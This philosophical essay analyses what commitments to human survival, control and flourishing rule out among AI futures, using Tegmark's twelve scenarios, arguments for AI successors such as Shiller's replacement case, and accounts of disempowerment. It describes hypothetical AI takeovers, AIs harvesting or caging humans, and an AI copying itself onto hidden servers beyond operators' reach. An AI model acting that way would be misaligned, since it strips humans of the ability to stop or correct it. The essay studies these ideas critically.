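# Human survival, human control and human flourishing as commitments about AI, and the futures each rules out

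## What are the three commitments, and how is a future tested against them?

Many people who write about advanced artificial intelligence believe that it must not displace humanity. They may mean that humans should survive, that humans should stay in charge of their civilisation, or that human lives should go well. A person can make one of these commitments without the others, and some futures would satisfy one but violate the other two.

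The "Zookeeper" scenario meets the commitment to human survival but not the commitments to human control and human flourishing. The physicist Max Tegmark describes it in *Life 3.0* (2017), in a chapter on the next ten thousand years. An all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive as an entertaining curiosity, much as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. The AI feeds them, keeps them safe, and varies their surroundings enough that they stay interesting to watch, but they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

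A Survival commitment is a promise that human beings will continue to exist. A Control commitment is a promise that humans will keep the deciding influence over their civilisation. A Flourishing commitment is a promise that human lives will go well, unless whoever makes the commitment explicitly includes other beings. People disagree about how to apply all three, because they disagree about who counts as human, what it takes to be in control and what makes a life good.

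Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Succession occurs when humanity's leading position passes to AI, whether or not humans remain alive, so the Zookeeper is a case of it. Replacement is succession in which no humans remain. Digital minds are minds that run on computers and may have interests of their own. They can be AI systems or copies of human brains (often called uploads).

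### Twelve futures to test with

The Zookeeper is one of twelve scenarios in Tegmark's chapter. He presents them as a range of possibilities and says the list is incomplete. He first asks the reader seven questions, three of which come close to the three commitments: whether humans should still exist, whether humans or machines should be in control, and whether to maximise good experiences, minimise suffering or leave that to resolve itself. His friends and colleagues did not agree on the best scenario, and those who liked one were usually bothered by something in it. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), an online poll that accompanied the book, covered similar questions and drew at least 14,866 responses from the public.

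| Scenario | Who is left | Who decides | How human lives go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads, superintelligences | Superintelligent AIs that respect property rights | Comfortable for many, wretched for some |
| Benevolent Dictator | Humans | One AI, openly | Luxurious, though many find them meaningless |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads | Humans | Free of want |
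| Gatekeeper | Humans, cyborgs, helper robots, one AI | Humans, except about building a rival superintelligence | Left to the humans |
| Protector God | Humans | One AI, in hiding, which mostly lets people choose | Happy, with some preventable suffering |
| Enslaved God | Humans and a confined AI | Whoever holds the AI captive | Anything from utopia to brutal repression |
| Conquerors | AI only | AI | Over |
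| Descendants | AI only, in the end | AI | Excellent until the last generation dies |
| Zookeeper | Some humans | One AI | Safe and unfulfilling |
| 1984 | Humans | A human-built surveillance state | Watched, with dissent dangerous |
| Reversion | About 100 million humans at first | Humans, once the AI has destroyed itself | Early-medieval farming |
| Self-Destruction | Nobody | Nobody | Over |

Conn (2017) compiled one-line versions of all twelve in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark co-founded.

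### What a commitment has to specify

A promise like "humanity will survive" is too vague to test a future against. The person making it first has to specify whom it covers, what it promises them, how much of it and for how long, and whether it is a strict prohibition or a goal to weigh against others.

Whether a future passes the survival test can depend on whom the commitment covers. In Reversion, a return to farming life begins with an engineered pandemic that cuts the world's population to about 100 million and is targeted to kill everyone who knows any science or technology. Humanity then has more than a thousand years free of worry about AI. This outcome is compatible with a commitment to the survival of the species, but not with a commitment to the survival of the people alive when the pandemic starts, since nearly all of them die.

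Whether a commitment to human control rules out the Protector God future depends on exactly what was promised. In this future, an AI raises human happiness only through interventions that preserve people's *feeling* of being in control of their destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. That is compatible with a promise that people will feel in charge, but much harder to reconcile with a promise that they will be in charge.

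The Zookeeper's AI may keep no more than a minimal breeding population of humans. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes, without claiming any evidence for it, that a sentient superintelligence might protect older species as insurance, in case something valuable would vanish with them. An AI acting on that principle would need only enough humans to preserve the sample. Tegmark also describes a version in which the designers built a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It confined them to a "happiness factory" stocked with virtual reality and recreational drugs, then put the rest of the Earth and the cosmos to other uses. The number was generous, but the designers made the mistake of leaving "happy" so open.

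Whether a future keeps a commitment also depends on how long the commitment must hold. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AGI systems (AIs with broad, human-like ability) take over as the world's government after a global war. The surviving humans lead pleasant, entertaining lives while the AIs quietly build enough robots to run an economy without people. Once the AIs no longer need humans, they harvest them and the rest of the living world for building material and fuel. Until then, a promise of survival to the species is intact and a promise of pleasant lives appears to be, so an inspection a year earlier would have found nothing broken. But requiring survival for ever is too strict. Tegmark points out that the warming Sun will boil off the oceans in about a billion years, and humans living as medieval farmers could do nothing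 about it. A promise of endless survival therefore rules out Reversion on astronomical grounds alone.

How strict the promise is interacts with how long it runs. An interactive set of charts, Globaia's *How It Could Go*, reports that superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and converts this to a risk of about 1 in 20,000 a year. That looks small. If the same yearly risk persisted for ten thousand years, the chance of extinction over the whole period would be

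1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 39%.

The figure is only an illustration, since nobody forecast that the rate would stay constant. It shows why a strict ban on *any* chance of extinction is hard to follow, because almost every course of action carries some chance, and small chances accumulate. Someone who treats survival as a goal to be weighed against others avoids that problem, but has to say how much risk they would accept and in return for what.

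### The test and its three verdicts

Once those five matters are settled, we test a future by asking whether it could come about without breaking the commitment. If it could, the commitment permits it, and otherwise the commitment rules it out. When the speaker's words allow two sensible ways of settling the five matters, and these lead to different answers, the verdict is that it depends on the reading.

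A commitment permits a future if it does not rule that future out. A Survival commitment, for example, permits the Zookeeper. A person who makes that commitment may still loathe the outcome, and would then have reason to commit to more than survival.

The words "come about" cover how a future is reached as well as what it is like once reached. Reversion might satisfy a promise to protect everyone now living if it were judged only by its villages, but the pandemic that leads to them breaks that promise.

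It can be unclear whether a future meets a commitment because either the future or the commitment is vague. Enslaved God is a vague future, since it can end in a world free of disease and poverty or in one where a few rulers use other people as slaves and gladiators. A Flourishing commitment permits Enslaved God, because some version of it satisfies the commitment, but rules out the version with the gladiators. Neither result depends on how the commitment is read, so the solution is to describe the future in more detail. More detail about the AI would not help with Protector God, because the uncertainty is about what "control" meant when somebody promised it.

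Only a strict commitment rules out any future in this sense. If survival is one goal among several, a large enough gain on another goal can outweigh it, and no future is excluded in advance. So the test treats a commitment as strict unless the person making it indicates otherwise.

### Which combinations are possible

Each of the three commitments is either kept or broken, which gives eight combinations. Three of these are impossible, because humans who do not survive can neither control anything nor flourish. That leaves four combinations in which humans survive and one in which they do not.

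One objection is that the dead can govern through the instructions they leave, as they do with wills. Tegmark considers a will that would bind humanity's AI heirs, and notes that no humans would be around to enforce it. No human could revise it when circumstances changed, either. Past humans would have influenced such a world, perhaps heavily, but no human would *keep* the deciding influence over it.

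The objection about flourishing is harder to assess because "Human lives will go well" has two meanings. It can mean that there will be human lives and they will go well, or only that any human lives that exist will go well, which would be true even if there were no humans. The count of five depends on the first, stronger meaning, but a politician who wanted to promise very little could use the second.

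All three commitments hold in Egalitarian Utopia, where robots meet everyone's material needs, property is abolished and no superintelligence exists. They may not last, because Tegmark suspects that technical progress would eventually produce a superintelligence there. Survival and control hold without flourishing in the repressive form of Enslaved God, where a handful of people make the decisions and most people suffer as a result. Whether rule by so few counts as human control is disputed. Survival and flourishing hold without control under the Benevolent Dictator, an AI that has ended poverty and disease, lets people choose among differently themed regions to live in, and punishes anyone who breaks its rules. Whether people flourish there is open to challenge, because many come to find their lives pleasant but pointless. Only survival holds in Zookeeper. None of the three holds in Conquerors,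 where AI kills everyone, or in Self-Destruction, where humanity drives itself extinct without superintelligence.

A sixth combination is possible if flourishing can include beings other than humans. In Descendants, each person is offered a robotic child who learns from them, adopts their values and makes them proud, while a worldwide one-child policy gradually phases humans out. By the end, human survival and human control are both lost. This future could still meet a Flourishing commitment that covers digital minds, if the robots have experiences and their lives go well. Neither condition is certain to hold. Tegmark raises the possibility that the robots are only playing along until the last humans die happy, and elsewhere he calls a cosmos settled by AIs without consciousness a meaningless waste of space.

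Extending the Flourishing commitment beyond humans can also make a future fail the test when it would otherwise pass. Egalitarian Utopia keeps all three commitments to humans, but its robots, which do nearly all the work and seem rather intelligent, are treated as slaves. If they can suffer, this future fails a Flourishing commitment that includes them.

Some of the twelve scenarios are hard to sort. In 1984, people built the state and staff it, which suggests human control. But Tegmark gives it draconian rules that nobody can change or challenge, so it is odd to say that humans hold the deciding influence. The Gatekeeper leaves humans in charge of everything except whether to build another superintelligence, which it prevents by sabotage and, if necessary, by erasing researchers' memories. Whether this one permanent veto breaks a Control commitment depends on how much control someone promised.

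Yes-or-no answers also hide differences of degree, which later cataloguers have tried to show. Globaia charts 34 futures by how much control humans keep and by human wellbeing, with no separate axis for survival. Of these futures, 26 are ways for humans and AI to coexist and 8 are routes to an AI takeover. *60+ Possible Futures* instead sorts futures by whether anyone builds AGI and whether humans survive, not by control or wellbeing.

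The positions on Globaia's chart are judgments, and so is the choice of which futures to include. Most of the scenarios involve surrendering control, as Globaia observes, but this isn't evidence that most of the *likely* futures do, because the thirty-four dots show only what people have thought to imagine, and a future that came up in three slightly different versions would count three times. The height of a single dot can be just as debatable. Whether the happiness factory belongs near the top or the bottom of such a chart depends on whether drugged contentment counts as faring well.

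## Does a commitment to human survival rule out replacement by AI successors?

Replacement leaves no humans, so a Survival commitment seems to rule it out. People who favour AI successors often answer that something of ours would still survive, such as our values or the intelligence that began on Earth. Whether that answer works depends on what must survive under the commitment.

A commitment to human survival has four common readings. The "people" reading requires those now alive to survive. Nearly all of them will die within about a century whatever AI does, unless medicine improves enormously, so this commitment can only sensibly mean that AI will not cut their lives short. The "species" reading requires *Homo sapiens* to survive, which it can do long after everyone now alive has died. The "descendants" reading requires humanity to have heirs in a broad sense, which includes uploads, heavily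 altered humans and perhaps robots that people raised as children. On the "intelligence" reading, it is enough that intelligent life from Earth continues, whatever it is made of and whatever it wants.

The descendants reading is the hardest to define. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that constructing beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our lives more meaningful, partly by giving us a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that go on after we die. But a robot might count as an heir because people built it, because it resembles them, or because it took on their values, and the first criterion would include even an AI that murders its makers.

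### Extinction and existential catastrophe

"Extinction" is similarly ambiguous. The philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of thinking about the subject, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If AI successors replaced us, our extinction would be terminal but not final.

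The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a different concept, existential risk, in 2002. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) reports his definition as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, meaning beings that can act on moral reasons, so his definition is less protective of humans than it sounds.

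A good AI successor would count as survival under Bostrom's definition, since an AI built on Earth is Earth-originating and intelligent (if "life" can include machines), and a good one would presumably realize some of its potential. It would also count under Ord's definition, provided it is a moral agent. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* argues that "us" is similarly loose in Ord's remark that "trillions of years lie ahead of us". Human bodies need oxygen, water and food, so they cannot reach other galaxies, and whoever is alive for most of those years may not be "us" in the ordinary sense.

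A promise to prevent existential catastrophe is therefore not a promise that any human being will be alive. Humans could also survive an existential catastrophe. If a few thousand people lived in a zoo forever, *Homo sapiens* would survive, but the outcome would be a catastrophe under both definitions because nearly all of the potential would be gone.

### Ten thousand people in a reserve

If an AI killed almost everyone but kept 10,000 people in a reserve, where they had children and the population held steady, the human species would survive. A commitment only to the survival of the species would therefore not rule out this outcome, even though only about one in 820,000 of the 8.2 billion people alive today would be spared.

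The table applies the four readings to this case and four others. "Depends" means that the reading gives no answer without more detail.

| Future | People now alive | The species | Descendants, broadly | Intelligent life from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills all but 10,000 people | Rules out | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Everyone freely uploads and no bodies remain | Depends | Rules out | Permits | Permits |
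| A last generation freely has no children and leaves no successors | Permits | Rules out | Rules out | Rules out |
| Tegmark's Descendants | Permits | Rules out | Depends | Permits |
| Tegmark's Conquerors | Rules out | Rules out | Depends | Permits |

The commitment in the last column, to the survival of intelligent life, is so weak that it permits Conquerors, the scenario in which AI kills every human being. Most people who say "humanity must survive" would be appalled to learn that they had committed to no more than this. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk also concerns the survival of intelligent life, so Conquerors counts as an existential catastrophe under it only if the AI then wastes its potential.

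If human survival means the survival of individual people, uploading everyone is hard to judge, because philosophers disagree about whether an upload is the same person or a copy. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, supposes that a person is a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires, as many philosophers hold. On that view, the chain could continue in a machine, so the species would disappear but its members would survive. Erler calls this "benign" extinction, as opposed to the usual "malignant" kind. If an upload is only a copy, though, everyone who signed up has died. Their consent means that nobody tricked or forced them into it, but it doesn't settle whether they survive.

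If the commitment is to the survival of the species, a generation that freely chooses to have no children breaks it, even though nobody is killed and nobody has a complaint. Someone who holds the commitment strictly might then be tempted to prevent those choices by force. A more careful promise would be that no *AI* will bring about the end of the species. That permits the childless generation but leaves the Descendants scenario in doubt, because there a worldwide one-child policy and the charm of the robot children together lead humans to die out, and it is unclear how free that choice was.

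Descendants also shows that the broad sense of "descendant" has to distinguish robot children who share their parents' values from those who only pretend to. Those who pretend can claim to be heirs only because of who built them.

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some objections are to the process, which can involve terror, pain and lives cut short. Others are to the state, in which no humans remain, however peacefully they died out. Under the people reading, a commitment to survival guards against the worst ways of going extinct but doesn't rule out the state, which is why it permits Descendants. Under the species reading, the commitment rules out the state but allows the murder of 8.2 billion people as long as a breeding population is left. Anyone who objects to both the process and the state therefore needs to commit to the survival of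 both people and the species.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017), designed a proposal that avoids the objections to the process. It goes roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that share every morally relevant trait of natural ones, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
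3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support better artificial lives more efficiently.
5. Humanity could die out in reasonable comfort, so the cost to those now living would be low.

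Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them the resources. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but leaves open whether it is an obligation. He doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children.

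Shiller assumes the first two premises. He sketches an argument for the first in a footnote: if the functions of neurons produce our behaviour, and engineers can reproduce those functions, then they can build creatures that act as we do. That would put considerable pressure on us to think that these creatures also have experiences. For the second, he points out that evolution selected for survival, not well-being, so there is no reason to expect the human design to be a happy one.

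Shiller argues for the third premise by noting that large policies affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. If we burn a great deal of coal, the people who suffer from it in two centuries will mostly be people who would never have existed otherwise, so they can't complain that we made them worse off. Most of us still think burning it would be wrong. Shiller infers that our duties to the future must concern how well off whoever lives will be, rather than sparing particular people a loss. And if it is wrong to choose a worse-off future population for a small benefit to ourselves, he sees no good way to deny that we should make a small sacrifice to choose a better-off one. He adds that nearly every long-term policy does some good and some harm, so we could hardly do anything if only the harms counted.

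This is a serious argument, and rejecting it outright is harder than it looks. Shiller himself says that readers may treat the paper as a *reductio*, an argument that one of its assumptions must be wrong because the conclusion is unacceptable. He suggests three assumptions they could reject: that artificial minds are possible and we could recognise them, that something could replace what is valuable in humans, or that we owe much to future generations.

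Doubt about machine consciousness weakens the case for replacement more than Shiller allows. He calls such doubt very reasonable but objects that it doesn't address the moral question. He is right about that, but replacement can't be undone. If humanity dies out and its successors turn out to have no experiences, nobody will be left to notice the mistake. Waiting another few centuries for a better theory of consciousness would mean forgoing some happy artificial lives, but it would keep the option of replacement open.

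The other weak point is the estimate of what humans would lose. Shiller measures this mainly by how comfortable the last humans would be. But a great many people want grandchildren, or want their language and religion to have human speakers and believers after them. Ending the species would frustrate those wishes even if it caused no pain. If those wishes count, premise 5 is false for most of the world's population.

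Shiller considers three other objections. The first is that imperfection makes life worthwhile. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks this is probably harder than starting afresh, and that improved humans would still need food and a lot of space. The third is that humans add diversity to the world, as gorillas and giant pandas do. He replies that artificial creatures could vary more than we do, but concedes that keeping "a token number" of humans in small communities would be "consistent with the spirit of the proposal".

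That concession matters more for a Survival commitment than for Shiller's argument. If the token number is 10,000, the outcome is the same as in the reserve case, but nobody has been killed to reach it. A commitment to protect both the people now alive and the species therefore permits a world in which 10,000 humans live in a few villages and artificial beings use almost everything else. To rule out that world, the commitment would have to specify how many humans there should be or cover something besides survival.

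### Partiality, and the value of humanity

Shiller expects people to dislike his conclusion and attributes this to their attachment to their own kind. He says this attachment leads to well-known biases in favour of our sex, subculture, race or species.

One can accept most of what he says about value, including that a theory on which only flesh and blood matters would be hard to justify and that the successors might be wiser and happier than we are, and still deny that this settles what we should do. Few people would agree to have their own family sterilised to make room for strangers, however kind and clever the strangers would be, and we don't usually think they are mistaken about the strangers' well-being. They are partial to their family, and people can be partial to humanity in the same way.

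This argument is incomplete, because a preference can be deep, even inborn, and still deserve no respect. Many people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and they rightly work to suppress it. So a defender of partiality has to explain why this preference is still acceptable on reflection when racial preference isn't. One difference is that racism denies things to people who already exist, while someone who declines to create artificial successors takes nothing from anybody, because the successors don't exist yet. That is a good answer to Shiller's plan as he describes it, but it will be much weaker once such beings exist and ask for resources.

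Partiality also protects less than it first appears to. A person can feel strong loyalty to everyone now alive without much loyalty to those who might one day descend from them. In that case, partiality supports living people, and the species matters mainly because they want it to continue. Partiality is also compatible with a great deal of slow change. If each generation comes from the last and approves of the next, the end result could differ from us as much as we differ from our ape ancestors, without anyone being replaced at any point.

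The moral philosopher Johann Frick offers a defence that doesn't depend on loyalty. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake, over and above the good of the individuals who will live. This helps to explain how extinction could be a loss even if it harmed no one, and why a better successor might not make up for it. Similarly, most linguists would refuse to trade the recordings of a dying language's last speakers for a new language if the recordings would be destroyed, even if they agreed that the new language was more expressive.

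Frick rests humanity's value on capacities such as reason, moral feeling, art and science, but a good AI successor might have all of these. If it did, he would need to explain why humanity itself should survive and not only its capacities. Humanity's final value also does little to settle how many people should survive. Shiller could agree that the species is worth preserving for its own sake and answer that 10,000 people are enough to preserve it. Frick's argument supports a Survival commitment on the species reading, so, like that reading, it allows humanity to survive only in small reserves.

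### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

Shiller assumes that designers can choose what the successors are like. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers the case in which they can't. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its makers want, and he asks which *unaligned* AIs we should be content to hand the universe to.

His definition is a bet. An AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. Score extinction as 0 and an aligned AI as 1. Then a good successor must be worth more than

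0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This is a high bar. Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by building it, though he added that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. If the AI would otherwise be worth no more than extinction, 25% gives it a score of 0.25, far short of 0.9. So even on his rather generous guess, a typical unaligned AI fails the test and only unusual ones could pass.

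Christiano distinguishes between an AI deserving moral concern, for example because it can suffer, and an AI having desires that it would be good to satisfy. People easily confuse these properties, but only the second makes an AI a good successor. He writes that we compare AI to children, but that comparing it to the corporations we create would be just as accurate, and few of us would be moved by an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of profit. He also worries that companies will make AIs that are very good at winning sympathy, and that anyone who doubts them will then look like a monster.

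*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later response to Christiano and others, argues that people score such futures so low because they picture a "paperclip maximizer", a stock example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It says they assume, with little argument, that an AI will have alien or random preferences unless somebody makes extraordinary efforts to prevent it. The objection is fair, since a caricature is poor evidence that unaligned AIs would be worthless. But rejecting the caricature only leaves us not knowing their value, and a score above 0.9 needs positive evidence.

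Christiano reaches much the same conclusion for a different reason. Even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would strongly prefer an aligned one and keep the successor as a fallback, because an aligned AI gives us longer to think before doing anything irreversible. His test for a good successor also sets aside the Survival commitment, since it mostly concerns what the AI would do with the other stars and galaxies. A successor could score 0.95 on it whether it left no humans on Earth or left them all there, though in the second case the issue would be the transfer of power.

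### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça want AI successors only if humanity is doomed anyway. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. But if climate change became irreversible, or one incurable virus followed another, they say we might build humanoid robots to carry on what was best in us.

Lavazza and Vilaça take their model for AI successors from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot will learn to impersonate her dying daughter. Each robot would observe one person and reproduce their voice, memories, tastes and affections. Since nobody could build billions of these robots, someone would have to choose whom to copy and which traits to leave out, and Lavazza and Vilaça propose letting an algorithm decide. The plan requires a slow catastrophe, because a sudden one,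 such as a nuclear war, would leave only the successors that people had already put in storage.

These robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would preserve part of our value because they could behave morally and keep human culture going. They might even restart life from chemical components and steer evolution towards beings like us. Only this last step could restore anything resembling our species, and it is by far the most speculative part of the scheme.

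The first of Erler's two main replies is that the effort spent on creating successors would be better spent on preventing extinction. He includes making AI safe in this, because a rogue superintelligence could kill us and then block the successors too. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be able to stop a rogue AI, but Erler points out that we would expect a friendly network that strong to prevent our extinction in the first place. He concedes that refusing to plan for the worst case would be irresponsible, so this reply makes the proposal a lower priority but doesn't refute it.

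Erler also doubts that this insurance would preserve much of value if the successors were unconscious machines, each improving its own field with nobody to notice. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we produced brilliant novels and chess games in that time. This is an appeal to intuition, and somebody who thinks that knowledge or virtue is valuable without experience won't share it. But Erler says the reasons for the plan would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

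Building such successors wouldn't break a Survival commitment, because the virus or the heat, not the robots, would have ended the species. It would keep the commitment only on the two broader readings. Developers who said the scheme would "save humanity" would be using the word in a sense that few of the people about to die would recognise.

### The Worthy Successor movement

Some people in the AI industry see AI successors as the goal rather than a fallback. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens at an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. A newsletter version of the article, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, places the event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI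 to be a tool for human flourishing. Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the symposium, replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Faggella argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is currently the torch. He asks why we should insist on humans if AI could carry that flame further and have experiences we can't imagine. He contrasts such "cosmic questions" with tying our moral aspirations forever to 23 chromosomes. This is the intelligence reading with consciousness added as a condition, so by Faggella's own standard, an unconscious successor would not preserve what matters.

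The argument also gives us no reason to build our replacements this century, even if we accept that humans need not survive for ever. Christiano's case for keeping options open applies fully here.

People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US AI policy attended, and the Vox article calls the view highly influential. Attendance is weak evidence of influence, because some may have come only to listen, Carson came to disagree, and the organisers chose whom to invite. But the view has better-known sympathisers. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), who holds that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it, although the machines may "displace us from existence". Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good, just as the inevitability of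 death is not usually a reason to hasten it.

Successionists also disagree about what should succeed us. Faggella wants consciousness to spread, while the founders of effective accelerationism, a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible, speak of the universe's drive towards intelligence. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay critical of successionism, describes a version that doesn't maximise anything but would replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's older models. The commenter says anyone who wants this is crazy, because such a society couldn't even sustain itself, but expects people to be more tempted by later models.

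In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers an explanation for why successionist ideas catch on. He argues that people who build AI, or whose friends do, feel an uncomfortable tension between this work and its possible results. They look for stories in which the work makes them heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Successionism is one such story. Others are that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first, or that the risk isn't so high.

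Kulveit's account may well be right, and it gives us a reason not to treat the number of successionists in San Francisco as evidence for successionism. But it doesn't show that successionism is false, since people can come to a true belief because it flatters them. A preference for humanity can be explained in the same way. Evolution gave us a fondness for our own kind whether or not our kind deserves it, which is more or less Shiller's complaint. If a view's origins were enough to refute it, both views would be refuted, and we would still have to weigh the arguments for each.

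In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) makes a different complaint, that the word "successionism" shields some people from criticism they deserve. Torres distinguishes people who want newly built AIs to displace us from those who want to *become* something else by merging with machines or uploading their minds. The second group often denounces the first, but Torres counts both as favouring the end of our species.

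Public statements tend not to make this distinction. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying in May 2026 that his company wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". Torres reports that Altman has also argued that "we" will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. The two statements are consistent, but if everyone merged thoroughly enough, *Homo sapiens* would be gone without any entity having replaced it. Elon Musk was even vaguer in October 2026, when he called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one), as quoted in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). Many readers took him to be endorsing replacement, though he did not say what would happen to the bootloader afterwards.

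Torres grants that some people want ordinary humans and their altered successors to live side by side, but thinks this is hopeless because posthumans who ran the world would have no use for us and would want the resources we used. Torres assumes they would keep only what was useful to them. People have treated most other animals that way, though they protect some, such as pandas, that aren't useful. If Torres is right, anyone who makes a Survival commitment on the species reading has to oppose the transformation as well as the takeover. On the descendants reading, the transformed humans are the survivors, so the transformation doesn't violate the commitment.

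## What must humans be able to do to count as in control?

A Survival commitment requires only that humans exist, while a Control commitment requires that they be able to do something. People who promise human control have different abilities in mind. They may mean that an operator can stop an AI system, that an institution such as a court or a regulator can overrule it, or that humanity can steer its civilisation, which means changing where that civilisation is heading and not only what a particular machine does.

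Official definitions of losing control differ in which of these levels they address. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is mostly an operator's ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is broader and includes scenarios in which people passively cede control, and gradual changes that give AI more economic, cultural and governmental influence.

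Control can hold at the two lower levels and fail at the highest. Suppose AI systems make nearly every lending decision in the world. At a bank in Lisbon, an employee can stop the bank's system within seconds, and enough trained staff remain to handle loans by hand for months. The national regulator can also overrule the system, and last year it made the bank reopen thousands of mortgage applications. The operator and the institution therefore both have real control.

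But lending helps determine which industries grow. Over twenty years, the banks' systems have moved credit towards companies that employ nobody, because those companies repay most reliably. Most people in most countries would like to reverse this. Any country that orders its banks to lend differently loses investment to its neighbours within days, and every attempt at a treaty has collapsed because each government expects the others to cheat. People can stop any one system and correct any of its decisions, but they can't change the systems' combined effect on the economy.

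This is an ordinary failure of humans to cooperate, and no AI has taken anything from anyone. It still breaks a Control commitment, which promises that humans will keep the deciding influence, however they might lose it.

Humans can also lose control at the lowest level while keeping it at the highest. If an AI copied itself onto hidden servers and only played chess there, no operator could stop it, but humanity would be as free to choose its future as before.

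### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to decide, and effective control is the ability to change what happens. The Lisbon bank has both, but it would have only formal control if the last employees who could assess a loan had retired ten years earlier. Someone could still press the button and the regulator could still give orders, but nobody would dare stop the system because that would stop all lending.

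*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how safeguards against AI could fail. It describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. To intervene effectively, people must notice the dangerous activity, find its source, have the authority to act, be able to isolate the right components, and have an independent way to do whatever the system was doing. An off switch helps only with isolating components, and only if someone knows which ones to switch off.

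Effective control can also exist without formal control, for example when a system has technical access to more than anyone authorised it to use. A promise of purely formal control is worth very little, because an AI that seized power would not need to repeal any laws. Humans could keep all their current legal rights without being able to use them.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

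The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment.

Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has legitimate power over the players, deciding how they train and who plays where with their consent and for their good. An AI that forced humans to maintain its power stations until it had enough robots would dominate them. Paid work is harder to classify. If power over people is legitimate only when someone uses it in order to benefit them, an AI that hires people purely for its own ends dominates them, however well it pays. If they only need to benefit in fact, whatever the AI's aim, good wages might make the arrangement legitimate. Bales favours the stricter view.

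Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life. An AI could incapacitate humans without giving them orders or even thinking about them. For example, it might take most of the world's farmland, metals and energy for a project of its own, leaving humans too little to feed and house themselves or to do much else that makes life worth living.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In one of Bales's cases, humans keep Earth and govern themselves well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The AIs might leave Earth alone because they have minimal concern for us, or because we have weapons destructive enough to deter conquest. Bales concedes that some people would not call this disempowerment, since humans still have a flourishing civilisation. The case is compatible with a Control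 commitment if "their civilisation" means human society, but breaks it if the phrase means everything that grows out of what humans began, because humans would control almost none of that.

Disenfranchisement is the most direct failure of a Control commitment. Incapacitation is closer to a failure of a Flourishing commitment, though people who spend every day looking for food are unlikely to be in control either.

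### How powerful would the AI have to be?

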